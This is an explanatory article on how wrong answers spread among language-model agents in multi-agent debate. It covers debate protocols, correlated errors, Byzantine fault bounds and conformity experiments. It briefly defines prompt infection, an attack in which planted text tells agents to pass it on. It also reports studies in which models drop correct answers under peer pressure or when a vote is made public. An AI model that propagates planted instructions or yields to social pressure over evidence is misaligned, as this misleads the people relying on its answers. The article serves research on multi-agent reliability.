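# How errors spread between cooperating language-model agents without an attacker

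## What does it mean for an error to spread between agents without an attacker?

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives messages, keeps some context and responds with answers or actions. Developers often put several agents on one task and let them read one another's work, hoping that one will catch what another missed. Sometimes, though, one agent makes a mistake, the others adopt it, and the group settles on an answer that most of its members did not start with. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, whereas in an attack called prompt infection, an attacker plants text with instructions for each agent to pass the same text on to others.

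### How a debate runs

Much of the evidence comes from multi-agent debate, a protocol in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Most later versions follow the one in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which proposed debate as a way to make models' answers more accurate.

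Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the steps out. Each agent first gets the question alone and produces an answer with its reasoning. In the next round it gets the question again, together with its own last response and everybody else's, and writes a new response. If M_i is the model behind agent i, q the question and a_i(t) the agent's response in round t, the revision step is

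a_i(t+1) = M_i(q, a_i(t), all a_j(t) with j ≠ i).

After a fixed number of rounds (two in Wynn and colleagues' experiments), the majority answer becomes the group's answer. In each round, agents receive a prompt to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. The prompt doesn't mark which response is correct. Wynn and colleagues also point out that "debate" has an older meaning in AI safety, where models argue in front of a judge as a way of overseeing them, but the debates here have no judge.

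Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, ran three-agent debates under two protocols that choose the final answer differently. Under voting, the agents state their final answers after the third turn and vote anonymously, and a tie extends the debate to at most five turns. Under what they call consensus, the group's answer is the last speaker's answer at the final turn, so one agent in effect decides for everyone after reading the exchange.

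In an invented example, agents debate how long a pump that adds 15 litres a minute will take to fill a 240-litre tank that is already a quarter full. The right answer is 12 minutes.

| | Alone | After reading the others once | After reading them twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | A quarter of 240 is 60, so 180 litres are missing. 180 / 15 = 12 minutes. | B points out that the tank has to reach 240 litres. 240 / 15 = 16 minutes. | 16 minutes. |
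| Agent B | The tank holds 240 litres and the pump adds 15 a minute. It takes exactly 16 minutes. | My calculation stands: 16 minutes. | 16 minutes. |
| Agent C | 180 litres to go, so 12 minutes. | I still get 12 minutes. | Both other agents agree on 16, so I must have missed something. 16 minutes. |

A vote before the first exchange gives 12 minutes, two to one, but a vote at the end gives 16, three to nothing. This is a case of wrong unanimity, in which all agents give the same incorrect answer. Agent B brought the other two around just by repeating its answer, without ever accounting for the 60 litres already in the tank. Real debates are usually messier than this, but they can also settle on a wrong answer that the agents state with confidence, as Du and colleagues acknowledged in 2023.

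### Benign groups, seed errors and adoption

Becker and colleagues call a group benign when every agent follows the protocol and none tries to deceive, though some may be wrong. The term describes only the agents, so false claims can still reach a benign group from a bad web page or a retrieved document. An agent can also produce a false claim itself by misreading a text or making something up. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, some agents receive a false passage written by another model that was instructed to mislead. The deceit happens before the debate, and the agents that read the passage pass on its content in good faith.

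The seed error is the first wrong claim or answer in the group, before any other agent has adopted it. In the tank example, it is agent B's "16 minutes". In longer work, it may be a single claim buried in a plan or a piece of code. Deciding when such a claim counts as wrong takes some care. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "atomic falsehood" as a minimal declarative claim that violates the task's standard of correctness. Such a claim can be a factuality error, a faithfulness error or both. A factuality error contradicts the answer key, a verified tool output or some other outside reference. A faithfulness error contradicts the evidence the agent had in front of it, or has no support there, as when an agent writes "according to the logs" about something the logs do not contain.

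An agent adopts a peer's claim when it takes the claim as its own answer or as a premise of its work. Xie and colleagues count a false claim as adopted if the agent's output either logically entails it or implicitly depends on it, so that the conclusion would no longer hold if the claim were removed from the agent's context. If an upstream agent wrongly names a software package as required, a downstream agent adopts the error by repeating the requirement, or by writing code that runs only with that package, even if it never mentions the package. An agent that quotes the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it. Searching the messages for the wrong phrase will therefore miss some adoptions and count some rejections as adoptions.

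We can use these tests to follow an error through a group. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. The average over n agents, S(t) = (1/n) Σ s_i(t), is the expected share of the group that has adopted it. Xie and colleagues call it false consensus when S(t) stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

A narrower measure is easier to apply to debates with short final answers. Becker and colleagues take the agents that did not see the false passage and disagreed with a given peer at one turn, and measure the fraction that hold that peer's answer at the next turn. Without the condition that they disagreed first, the measure would count an agent that had the wrong answer all along as misled by its peer.

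### Copying, common cause and persuasion

When two agents end a debate with the same wrong answer, one may have copied it from the other. That would be conformity, a change of answer caused by what peers say rather than by a sound reason they give. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a simple way to isolate the effect of peers. Each model answers a question alone, then answers it again after a message saying that several peer models all agree on a different answer. Nothing else about the question changes, so the message is the likely cause of a switch, though some answers may vary just because the model was asked twice.

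But both agents may have been wrong before they communicated. Errors can have a common cause, such as shared training data, that makes agents wrong together without any communication. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard, where every model answers alone. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies and architectures.

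Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because most questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest, and two models could both choose it without having much else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten benchmark families. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong option was, and counted only the agreement beyond what this and the pair's own error rates predict. This excess agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, averaged about 0.17 among the pairs whose free-form writing was most alike by a compression-based measure, and about 0.09 among the least alike. Diversity seems to help, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than the baseline predicts.

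Part of the remainder is probably due to some questions being hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) looks at models that try to read the same teammate's behaviour. It finds that a statistical model containing only the teammate's difficulty and each model's accuracy predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the models erred independently. Mixing different models does not remove that part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can hurt a majority vote. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. No error spread between the models, since the vote only pools their answers.

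A common cause can also act during a conversation, where it is easy to mistake for influence. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) gave two agents opposed or similar opinions on a five-point scale, let them argue for five rounds on topics from climate change to pizza, and measured their positions after each round. The agents usually moved closer together, mostly within the first round. The researchers then fitted a model with separate terms for the partner's influence and the language model's own default view, and the default view had the larger effect in most of the six models tested. In those models, the agents converged mainly because both moved back toward the default view, although an observer would think they had convinced each other. The topics were matters of opinion, mostly without a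 correct answer, and several of the models were small, so the relative sizes of the two effects may not carry over to factual debates, but a shared default can be mistaken for influence there too.

The remaining possibility is that an agent changed its answer because a peer gave it a sound argument, which is the purpose of debate. If agent A in the tank example had pointed to the 60 litres and agent B had redone the sum, the log would show the same outward event as before, an agent replacing its answer with a peer's. *Conformity Mitigations* therefore measures two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when peers press a wrong one, and receptivity is how often a model that was wrong accepts a correct answer from its peers. An agent that never yields would score perfectly on resistance but could never be corrected in a debate. Even high receptivity does not prove that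 an agent changed its answers because of arguments, since an agent that follows any majority will also follow a correct one.

Final answers alone show very little about whether an error spread. Researchers also need each agent's answer from before the exchange, to identify the errors that were there from the start. They also need an exposure-matched baseline, which is a vote among agents that saw the same inputs as the debaters but never communicated. Becker and colleagues build theirs from three independent samples of the same model, and give the false passage to as many samples as there were misinformed debaters. If the debate does better or worse than that vote, communication may be the cause. Finding out whether an agent responded to a good reason or merely to pressure requires a further test, such as showing it the peer's answer without the argument.

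### What a fault bound promises

Engineers had a theory of groups with unreliable members long before language models existed. Its central quantity is the fault bound, the largest number f of participants that can be faulty without breaking a protocol's guarantee.

The simplest case is a majority vote on a question with one right answer. If at most f of n voters are wrong and the rest answer correctly, at least n − f votes are correct. The correct answer wins whenever n − f is greater than f, that is, when n ≥ 2f + 1. Three voters can therefore reach the right answer with one of them wrong, and five can with two wrong.

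This assumes that everyone sees the same votes. A participant with a Byzantine fault may misbehave in any way at all, including sending different messages to different peers. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who pictured generals around an enemy city, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. (They were nearly Albanian generals, until a colleague remarked that there were Albanians outside Albania, as Lamport recalls in his note on the paper.)

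If one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones cannot guarantee that they will act together. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He must obey the commander in case the commander is loyal, and lieutenant 2 must obey the order he received for the same reason. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

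Adding a fourth general solves this problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays it to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values he has received. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two true copies of the order, which outvote the false one. If the commander lies, he may send three different orders, but after the relay all three lieutenants have the same three values and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement among n generals, f of whom are traitors, requires n ≥ 3f + 1. Unforgeable signatures on the messages remove that requirement.

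Byzantine agreement makes the loyal participants act on the same value and, if the sender is loyal, on the value it sent. It does not make that value true, since a broken radar can give every processor the same wrong reading. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, add that the inequality guarantees only that a working algorithm exists, and that prompted agents may not be running one. They asked 15 agents built on a small Llama model to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. With no Byzantine agents present, they agreed in 60% to 90% of trials, depending on the settings. These figures are rough because each setting had only ten trials, but the natural expectation would have been agreement in every trial.

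People understandably want such a bound for language-model agents anyway. Lamport and colleagues wrote that, without intrinsically reliable components, the only way they knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. Language models are not intrinsically reliable, but they are easy to replicate. A designer who could say "at most two of these agents will be wrong" could use the inequality to calculate how many agents to run, without knowing in advance which two would be wrong. Anand and Pappas hope for this kind of guarantee, one that holds for the collective even when its individual members are unreliable.

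A Byzantine fault model covers errors without an attacker only if agents that make honest mistakes count towards f, the number of Byzantine agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides Byzantine agents into adversarial ones, which depart from the protocol, and faulty ones, which follow it but give incorrect or noisy answers. It calls the faulty ones "temporary" Byzantine agents because they may correct their answers in a later round after reading better ones.

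The same exchange can also spread an error. The tank debate began with one of three agents wrong, the most that n ≥ 2f + 1 allows, so a vote at that point would have been correct. Two rounds later all three were wrong, though none had broken the protocol. A common cause can also make more than f agents wrong before the first message, but then the designer at least has a fixed number to estimate. With contagion, the number of wrong agents can grow because they talk, yet the designer chooses f before they start. Whether the classical bounds still hold depends on what counts as a fault and when faults are counted.

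## Does debate spread wrong answers more than it corrects them?

In most experiments, debate spreads wrong answers about as much as it corrects them. A group's answer after a debate is usually about as accurate as a majority vote taken beforehand, though it is sometimes a few points better or much worse. The result depends largely on whether the majority was right to begin with and whether the agents respond to one another's arguments or only to the answers.

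### One misinformed agent among three

Becker and colleagues ran the most direct test, using three open-weight models (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) and three kinds of question: fill-in-the-blank sentences that need common sense (WinoGrande), short moral judgements (ETHICS), and trivia questions that take several steps to answer (Complex Web Questions). Three copies of one model debated each question. Before the debate, k of the copies, from zero to three, received a passage with a false claim that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers did not warn these agents that the passage might be false, but in a separate test a one-sentence warning recovered part of the loss. They compared the debate with the exposure-matched vote for every k.

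The false passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points across all models and tasks. Irrelevant passages and empty filler lowered it by at most 6 points in all but one case, so the harm came from the false content, not the extra text.

With one misinformed agent, debate never did significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it did worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the agents voted at the end. Without debate, two uninformed samples will usually outvote the misinformed one, but in a debate it can persuade them.

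With two or three misinformed agents, the result reversed. For GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, debate beat the matched vote on all three tasks, by up to 24 points when the agents voted and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer decided. Llama-3.3 gained only on the moral questions and, with all three agents misinformed, on the trivia. On the commonsense sentences, its debates stayed about 7 points below the vote. Three misinformed agents can still help one another because the passage doesn't mislead every agent that reads it. In the debates with a single misinformed agent, that agent opened with the intended wrong answer 30% to 64% of the time. Even so, debates among three misinformed agents scored 16 to 45 points below one agent that had never seen the passage.

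When no agent was misinformed, the results of debate and voting did not differ significantly in 16 of 18 comparisons. Debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for voting.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of an ordinary mistake, because the debates used only passages that two models had both confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer. On the commonsense and moral questions, the confirmed passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the rest did. The two checking models also served as debaters, and they agreed with each other only moderately. A smaller problem is that the system prompt for debates lowered Llama-3.3's accuracy on the trivia questions from 64% to 53% before any debate took place, so some of the difference between debate and vote on that task may not come from communication. Every group consisted of copies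 of one model speaking in a fixed order.

### How the false answer spread

Becker and colleagues found that when two agents disagreed, an uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt a misinformed agent's answer than another uninformed agent's, even though the misinformed agent had a passage to quote. Between the first and second turns, it was somewhat less likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer, for every model and task, partly because an uninformed dissenter is usually right. The false answer still drew more switches in total, with 17 to 53 per hundred debates against 3 to 15 towards an uninformed peer's answer, because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often. It held a different answer from a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent.

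Speaking order also mattered. Uninformed agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in only 0% to 17% when it spoke first. The way adoption was measured may explain part of this gap. If later speakers can read earlier answers within a turn, the count leaves out peers that the first speaker convinced immediately and includes only those that saw its answer and still disagreed at the end of the turn. Speaking last has a more obvious advantage when the group adopts the last speaker's answer. With one misinformed agent, a final vote beat this rule by 6 to 13 points on the moral questions for every model, and on the commonsense sentences for GPT-OSS. Most of that difference came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last.

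True information also spread, and on one task it spread better than false information. On the commonsense sentences, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent caused 25% to 28% of the damage from giving it to all three. On the trivia questions the difference was smaller, and for GLM-4.7 it disappeared.

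But the misinformed agents seldom recovered. In another set of five-agent debates, only 10% to 36% of those that started out wrong were right at the end. When the uninformed majority won, it was mainly because it had more votes.

### Weak and strong models together

Wynn and colleagues let models of different ability debate and planted no false passages, so the errors were the models' own. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which alone scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also tested the groups on commonsense questions (CommonSenseQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each result covers 100 questions and is averaged over five runs. The table shows, for six of the ten groups, the percentage of questions the majority answered correctly before and after two rounds of debate.

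| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
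| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons across ten groups and three tasks. The average change was −3.4 points on both common sense and general knowledge, and +0.3 on mathematics. Many of the individual changes could be due to chance, since the standard errors run up to about 4 points. The losses of 7 to 12 points are harder to attribute to chance, and nearly all are in groups without GPT-4o-mini.

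Combining a strong model with weaker ones can lower accuracy a lot even without debate. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. A vote with two Mistral agents scored 65.8%, and debate lowered that to 58.8%. So about 17 points of the loss came from giving the weaker models two of the three votes, and 7 came from the debate.

Wynn and colleagues also followed individual agents from round to round and found that they switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This could happen even if wrong answers were no more persuasive than right ones, because a group that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a group starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a debate that turns 10% of the right answers wrong and corrects 30% of the wrong ones loses eight right answers and gains six.

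*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, shows that wrong agents can frequently sway correct ones with little change in overall accuracy. It ran a debate between three Qwen3-4B agents that differed only in how randomly they sampled their words. When the agents disagreed at first, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. Yet the debate's accuracy was 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for the model alone, because agents that agree from the start have nothing to debate. When Qwen3-4B debated two weaker models, the group scored 3.29 points below Qwen3-4B alone.

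### What copying does to a vote

Debate can make a group worse even if wrong answers are no more persuasive than right ones. Suppose three agents answer a question and two of them are right. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies the answer of one of the other two, also chosen at random. This repeats until all three agree.

With probability 1/3 we choose the wrong agent, which has only right answers to copy, and the group moves to three right. With probability 2/3 we choose a right agent, which copies the wrong one half the time, so the group moves to one right with probability 1/3 as well. Otherwise nothing changes. A group with one right agent is, by the same reasoning, equally likely to go up to two or down to none. Let r be the probability that the group ends up right when two agents are right, and s the same probability when one is. Then

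r = 1/2 + s/2 and s = r/2, which gives r = 2/3.

The group therefore ends with the wrong answer in one run out of three. An immediate majority vote would have been right every time.

Debate does not lower the agents' average accuracy. Two of the three agents are right at the start. At the end, all three are right in two thirds of the runs and none are right in the rest, so the average is still two. But the agents are now always right or wrong together, so a vote among them is only as accurate as a single agent.

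If only one of the three agents is right at the start, a vote would always fail, but copying leads to the right answer in one run out of three. Becker and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with debate doing worse than the vote when a minority was misinformed and better when a majority was. Their gains with a misinformed majority are therefore weak evidence that the agents reasoned one another out of the error. The commonsense sentences are better evidence, because true information spread further than false information there, while blind copying should spread both equally well.

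Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved a more general version of this result. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After a round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. Take an agent with total weight A, a share p of it on the correct answer, and suppose it reads m answers, including its own. If the agents that gave those answers have the same p on average, then the expected number of correct answers among the m is mp, and the agent's expected share after the update is

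(Ap + mp) / (A + m) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates still drift, some of them to a wrong answer, but the average across debates doesn't change. Choi and colleagues connect this to Pólya's urn, a probability model in which someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The mix of colours in any one urn can become very lopsided, but each colour's expected share stays the same.

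The proof assumes symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This is reasonable for copies of one model that all read one another. It can fail when a strong model debates weak ones, and for such groups the researchers show that a collective measure of correctness stays constant instead. I think the more important restriction is in the update itself.

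The theorem describes agents that only count answers. They give every answer the same weight, however good or bad the argument behind it, so a correct argument has no advantage. Whether real agents behave this way has to be tested by experiment.

Choi and colleagues ran such experiments with five agents on seven benchmarks. The individual agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. For Llama-3.1-8B, a vote before any debate averaged 72.4%, two rounds of debate 69.3% and five rounds 67.6%, and the vote beat the two-round debate on five of the seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same three averages were 76.9%, 73.8% and 70.5%, but the gap after two rounds comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two were within half a point of each other on average. Neutral copying can't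 fully explain the arithmetic result, because the debate scored lower than a single agent, which got 81%.

In another test, the researchers kept agents from changing an answer once it was correct. This raised the accuracy of the five-round Qwen debates from about 71% to 83%, well above the vote, because agents had often found the right answer and then given it up. The method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answers.

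Newer models do slightly better. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared three rounds of debate with the initial vote for three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. Debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B. However, unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than among agents that reflected alone. The researchers excluded questions on which their software could not read every agent's answer. Unreadable answers count as errors and are most common in the first round, so including them would have made debate look better than it was.

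### When debate beats a vote

If counting answers makes debate neutral, then debate needs agents that can tell a good answer from a common one. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proved that debate beats the initial majority vote under assumptions of this kind. In their model, an agent tries to infer the right way to understand a question, which they call the latent concept θ. It treats the other agents' responses z₁, …, zₙ to the question x as evidence:

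P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ).

The theorem assumes that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the right concept better than any other. It also assumes that the right concept is the one most likely to lead to the correct answer, that the question fits this concept best, and that no agent rules it out in advance. Finally, the agents' responses must be independent once the concept is fixed.

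In this model, one response can outweigh several others if it fits the right concept much better than they fit the wrong one. To use invented numbers for the tank example, suppose an agent's explanation about the 60 litres is nine times as likely under the right understanding of the problem as under the wrong one, and two answers of "16 minutes" are each four times as likely under the wrong one. If those two answers are independent, the evidence favours the wrong understanding by 16 to 9. If one agent copied the other, its answer adds nothing, and the evidence favours the right understanding by 9 to 4. An agent that cannot tell that the second answer is a copy will count both and reach the wrong conclusion.

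Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases, but they consider it a reasonable assumption when agents produce their responses in parallel. That is a fair defence for the first round if the agents don't share the same biases. From the second round on, however, every agent has read the others' responses, so the theorem's assumption is least justified in the cases where errors spread.

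*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two theorems don't contradict each other. One describes symmetric agents that exchange answers without any sign of which is correct, and the other describes agents that have such a sign and use it. To find out which description fits a given debate, we have to count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong.

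Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, provide the bookkeeping. Before the debate, every question falls into one of three groups: the majority is right, the majority is wrong but some agent is right, or no agent is right. Call the shares of these groups V, H and N. Zhao and colleagues call H the recoverable headroom, because a better way of choosing among the existing answers could recover those questions. The gain from debate over the vote is then

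gain = H·R + N·I − V·L,

where R is the fraction of the headroom that debate recovers, I is the fraction of questions it gets right although no agent had the answer, and L is the fraction of the majority's right answers that it spoils. This holds for any debate, since it only adds up the cases.

Suppose the majority is right on 70 of 100 questions, one agent is right but outvoted on 10, and no agent is right on 20. If debate corrects the group's answer on 4 of the 10 and 1 of the 20, the group gains 5 right answers. That gain disappears if debate also changes 5 of the 70 right answers to wrong ones. Because the majority's right answers so outnumber the outvoted ones, a debate that recovers 40% of the outvoted answers still does harm if it overturns more than about 7% of the majority's right answers.

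The potential gain over majority voting is often large enough to be worth pursuing. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and Chen, 2026), three different models debated questions from six benchmarks. When they disagreed, the minority was right about one time in four. Picking the right side every time would have raised accuracy about 10 points above majority voting.

Zhao and colleagues found that debate can eliminate this headroom. They made slightly different agents by adding random noise to the weights of one model, Qwen3-4B, and selected four whose answers complemented one another. On 300 general-knowledge questions, the initial vote was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one agent was right 84.0% of the time. After five rounds of debate, the vote's accuracy had risen 4 points to 76.3%, but the share of questions on which at least one agent was right had fallen almost 8 points, also to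 76.3%. Debate had corrected some errors but also removed right answers, so whenever the final vote was wrong, no agent had the right answer for a judge or a different voting method to select.

Some of the gain in their experiments comes from the conversation. Averaged over several groups and benchmarks, their final judging step raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the agents' first answers. When they applied it after debate, accuracy reached 78.3% with two rounds and 78.5% with three. In another comparison, ordinary debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight test sets, 3.2 points above a vote of 20 samples, but 2.5 of those points came from a single set of 60 moral questions. With a different model, OLMo-3-7B, all four groups tested on competition mathematics ended below their initial vote, although they had room to improve on it by 3 to 6 points.

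Zhao and colleagues also directly tested whether agents respond to the content of an argument. They took right and wrong reasoning from peers, removed every mention of the answer and matched the texts in length. On both datasets, both language models leaned more towards the correct answer after reading the right reasoning than after reading the wrong reasoning. These agents were doing more than counting answers, so the neutral model doesn't fully describe them. The smaller and older Qwen2.5-3B showed no improvement over rounds of debate, as the neutral model predicts.

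Another way to limit the damage is to debate only when the first answer is uncertain. In the method of Yoa and colleagues, a leader answers alone and stops if it gave high probabilities to the words of its answer. Otherwise, it consults one peer at a time, starting with a critic. On 500 competition mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a single agent scored 80.0%, a vote of seven samples 86.4%, ordinary debate 74.8% and the selective method 87.2%. The selective method used less than a tenth as many tokens as ordinary debate. With GPT-4.1-mini, all four approaches scored between 73.0% and 74.2% on the same problems, so the large advantage over debate depends on the model.

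Yoa and colleagues prove that their method is more accurate than the leader alone by at least u·ρ·δ. Here u is the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, ρ is the chance that a consulted peer supplies a correct seed, and δ is the improvement that such a seed brings. The proof assumes that consulting peers without a correct seed leaves the leader no worse off on average. This is a big assumption, because an error could spread when an unsure leader has the right answer and a peer has a wrong one. The method also doesn't correct confident errors. Across both models, 14.5% of the answers in the most confident group were wrong, and the leader would never have put those up for debate.

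Most of these experiments used small or older models, and newer ones may be harder to sway toward either right or wrong answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on opinion questions among GPT-5.6 models and in mixed groups with two open-weight models. Agents kept the same answer between their first and last turns in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even though some had instructions to be hostile to one another's positions. If agents changed their answers this rarely on factual questions, debate would spread few errors and correct few. However, the result may not carry over to questions like the one about the tank, because on opinion questions no agent can show another that it has made a mistake.

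## Why does an agent that was right adopt a peer's wrong answer?

An agent may give up a correct answer because it treats the other agents' answers as evidence that it made a mistake, or because something in the prompt favours agreement, whether or not the others are likely to be right. A debate log looks the same in both cases. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in the 1950s when they studied how people respond to a unanimous group, and many experiments on language models use their designs.

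### Two reasons people yield

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked college students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each student sat in a group of seven to nine people, and all the others were working for Asch. On 12 of 18 trials, they unanimously named the same wrong line. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students went along with the group in 36.8% of these trials. About a quarter of them never did. (The comparison with language models below uses 32%, from an earlier report by Asch.)

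A single opponent had almost no effect, with an error rate of 3.6%. Two opponents raised the rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger majorities added little. The error rate fell to a quarter of its usual level when one other person gave the right answer, and to 9% when the one dissenter was even more wrong than the majority.

The students gave different reasons for yielding. Some quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others did not want to spoil the experiment, or tried to hide what they saw as a defect in themselves.

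In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published the same year, Deutsch and Gerard gave the two motives the names psychologists still use. Normative influence makes people conform to what others expect of them, and informational influence makes them accept what others say "as evidence about reality". The two usually occur together, so to separate them Deutsch and Gerard varied the social situation and kept the lines the same.

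Students who answered face to face made an average of 7.1 errors in the group's direction over two series of 18 judgements, while those who answered by pressing a button in a booth made 5.9. Some of the students in booths had not realised that their answers were anonymous, which probably weakened the effect of anonymity. When the most accurate groups could win theatre tickets, students in booths made 12.5 errors, and 7 of the 15 mentioned an obligation to the others. Students who first wrote their own judgement on a sheet of paper made only 1.4 to 2.5 errors.

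Asch's result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. The drop suggests that some people went along with an answer they did not believe, though payment may also make people look more carefully.

### Do models respond to social pressure?

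A model's answers can depend on a prompt that describes a reputation to protect, even though the model has none. Questions with a correct answer are a poor test of this, because a model that follows its peers may just be using their answers as evidence.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a choice with no correct answer. They told each model that it was in a meeting to choose a fruit to display in a room, gave it a private preference for, say, the apple, and told it that several others preferred the banana. The model then voted. The prompt described either a secret ballot or one that showed who had voted for what. The type of ballot is not evidence of which fruit is better, so a model that weighs only evidence should vote the same way in both conditions.

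With four peers, four of the six models followed their peers more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot, but it followed its peers more often when the prompt said that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama-3.1-8B did not follow its peers in any condition. The other five models also followed more often when the peers had supposedly seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, so the same models responded both to scrutiny of their vote and to their peers' apparent first-hand knowledge.

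This is evidence that models react to descriptions of social pressure. It doesn't show that the same pressure would make them give up an answer they had good reason to believe, because changing a preference about fruit has no downside. The researchers ran each prompt 120 times, but the repetitions add little for the three models run at temperature 0, where answers hardly vary.

### How often right answers are lost

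Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. A model first answers each question alone, then answers again after six scripted peers, under four protocols. Two protocols have a single round, and the peers all answer correctly in one and wrongly in the other. In the "trust" protocol, the peers answer earlier questions correctly and then agree on a wrong answer. In the "doubt" protocol, they answer earlier questions wrongly and then agree on the right answer. Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were correct.

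The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong, for the largest model of each family.

| Model | Peers wrong, one round | Trust: peers right before, wrong now | Doubt: peers wrong before, right now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

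Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the last column measures how often a model rejects its peers' answer, because it counts wrong answers given when all six peers are right. The high rates there suggest that a bad record makes models distrust peers even when those peers are right.

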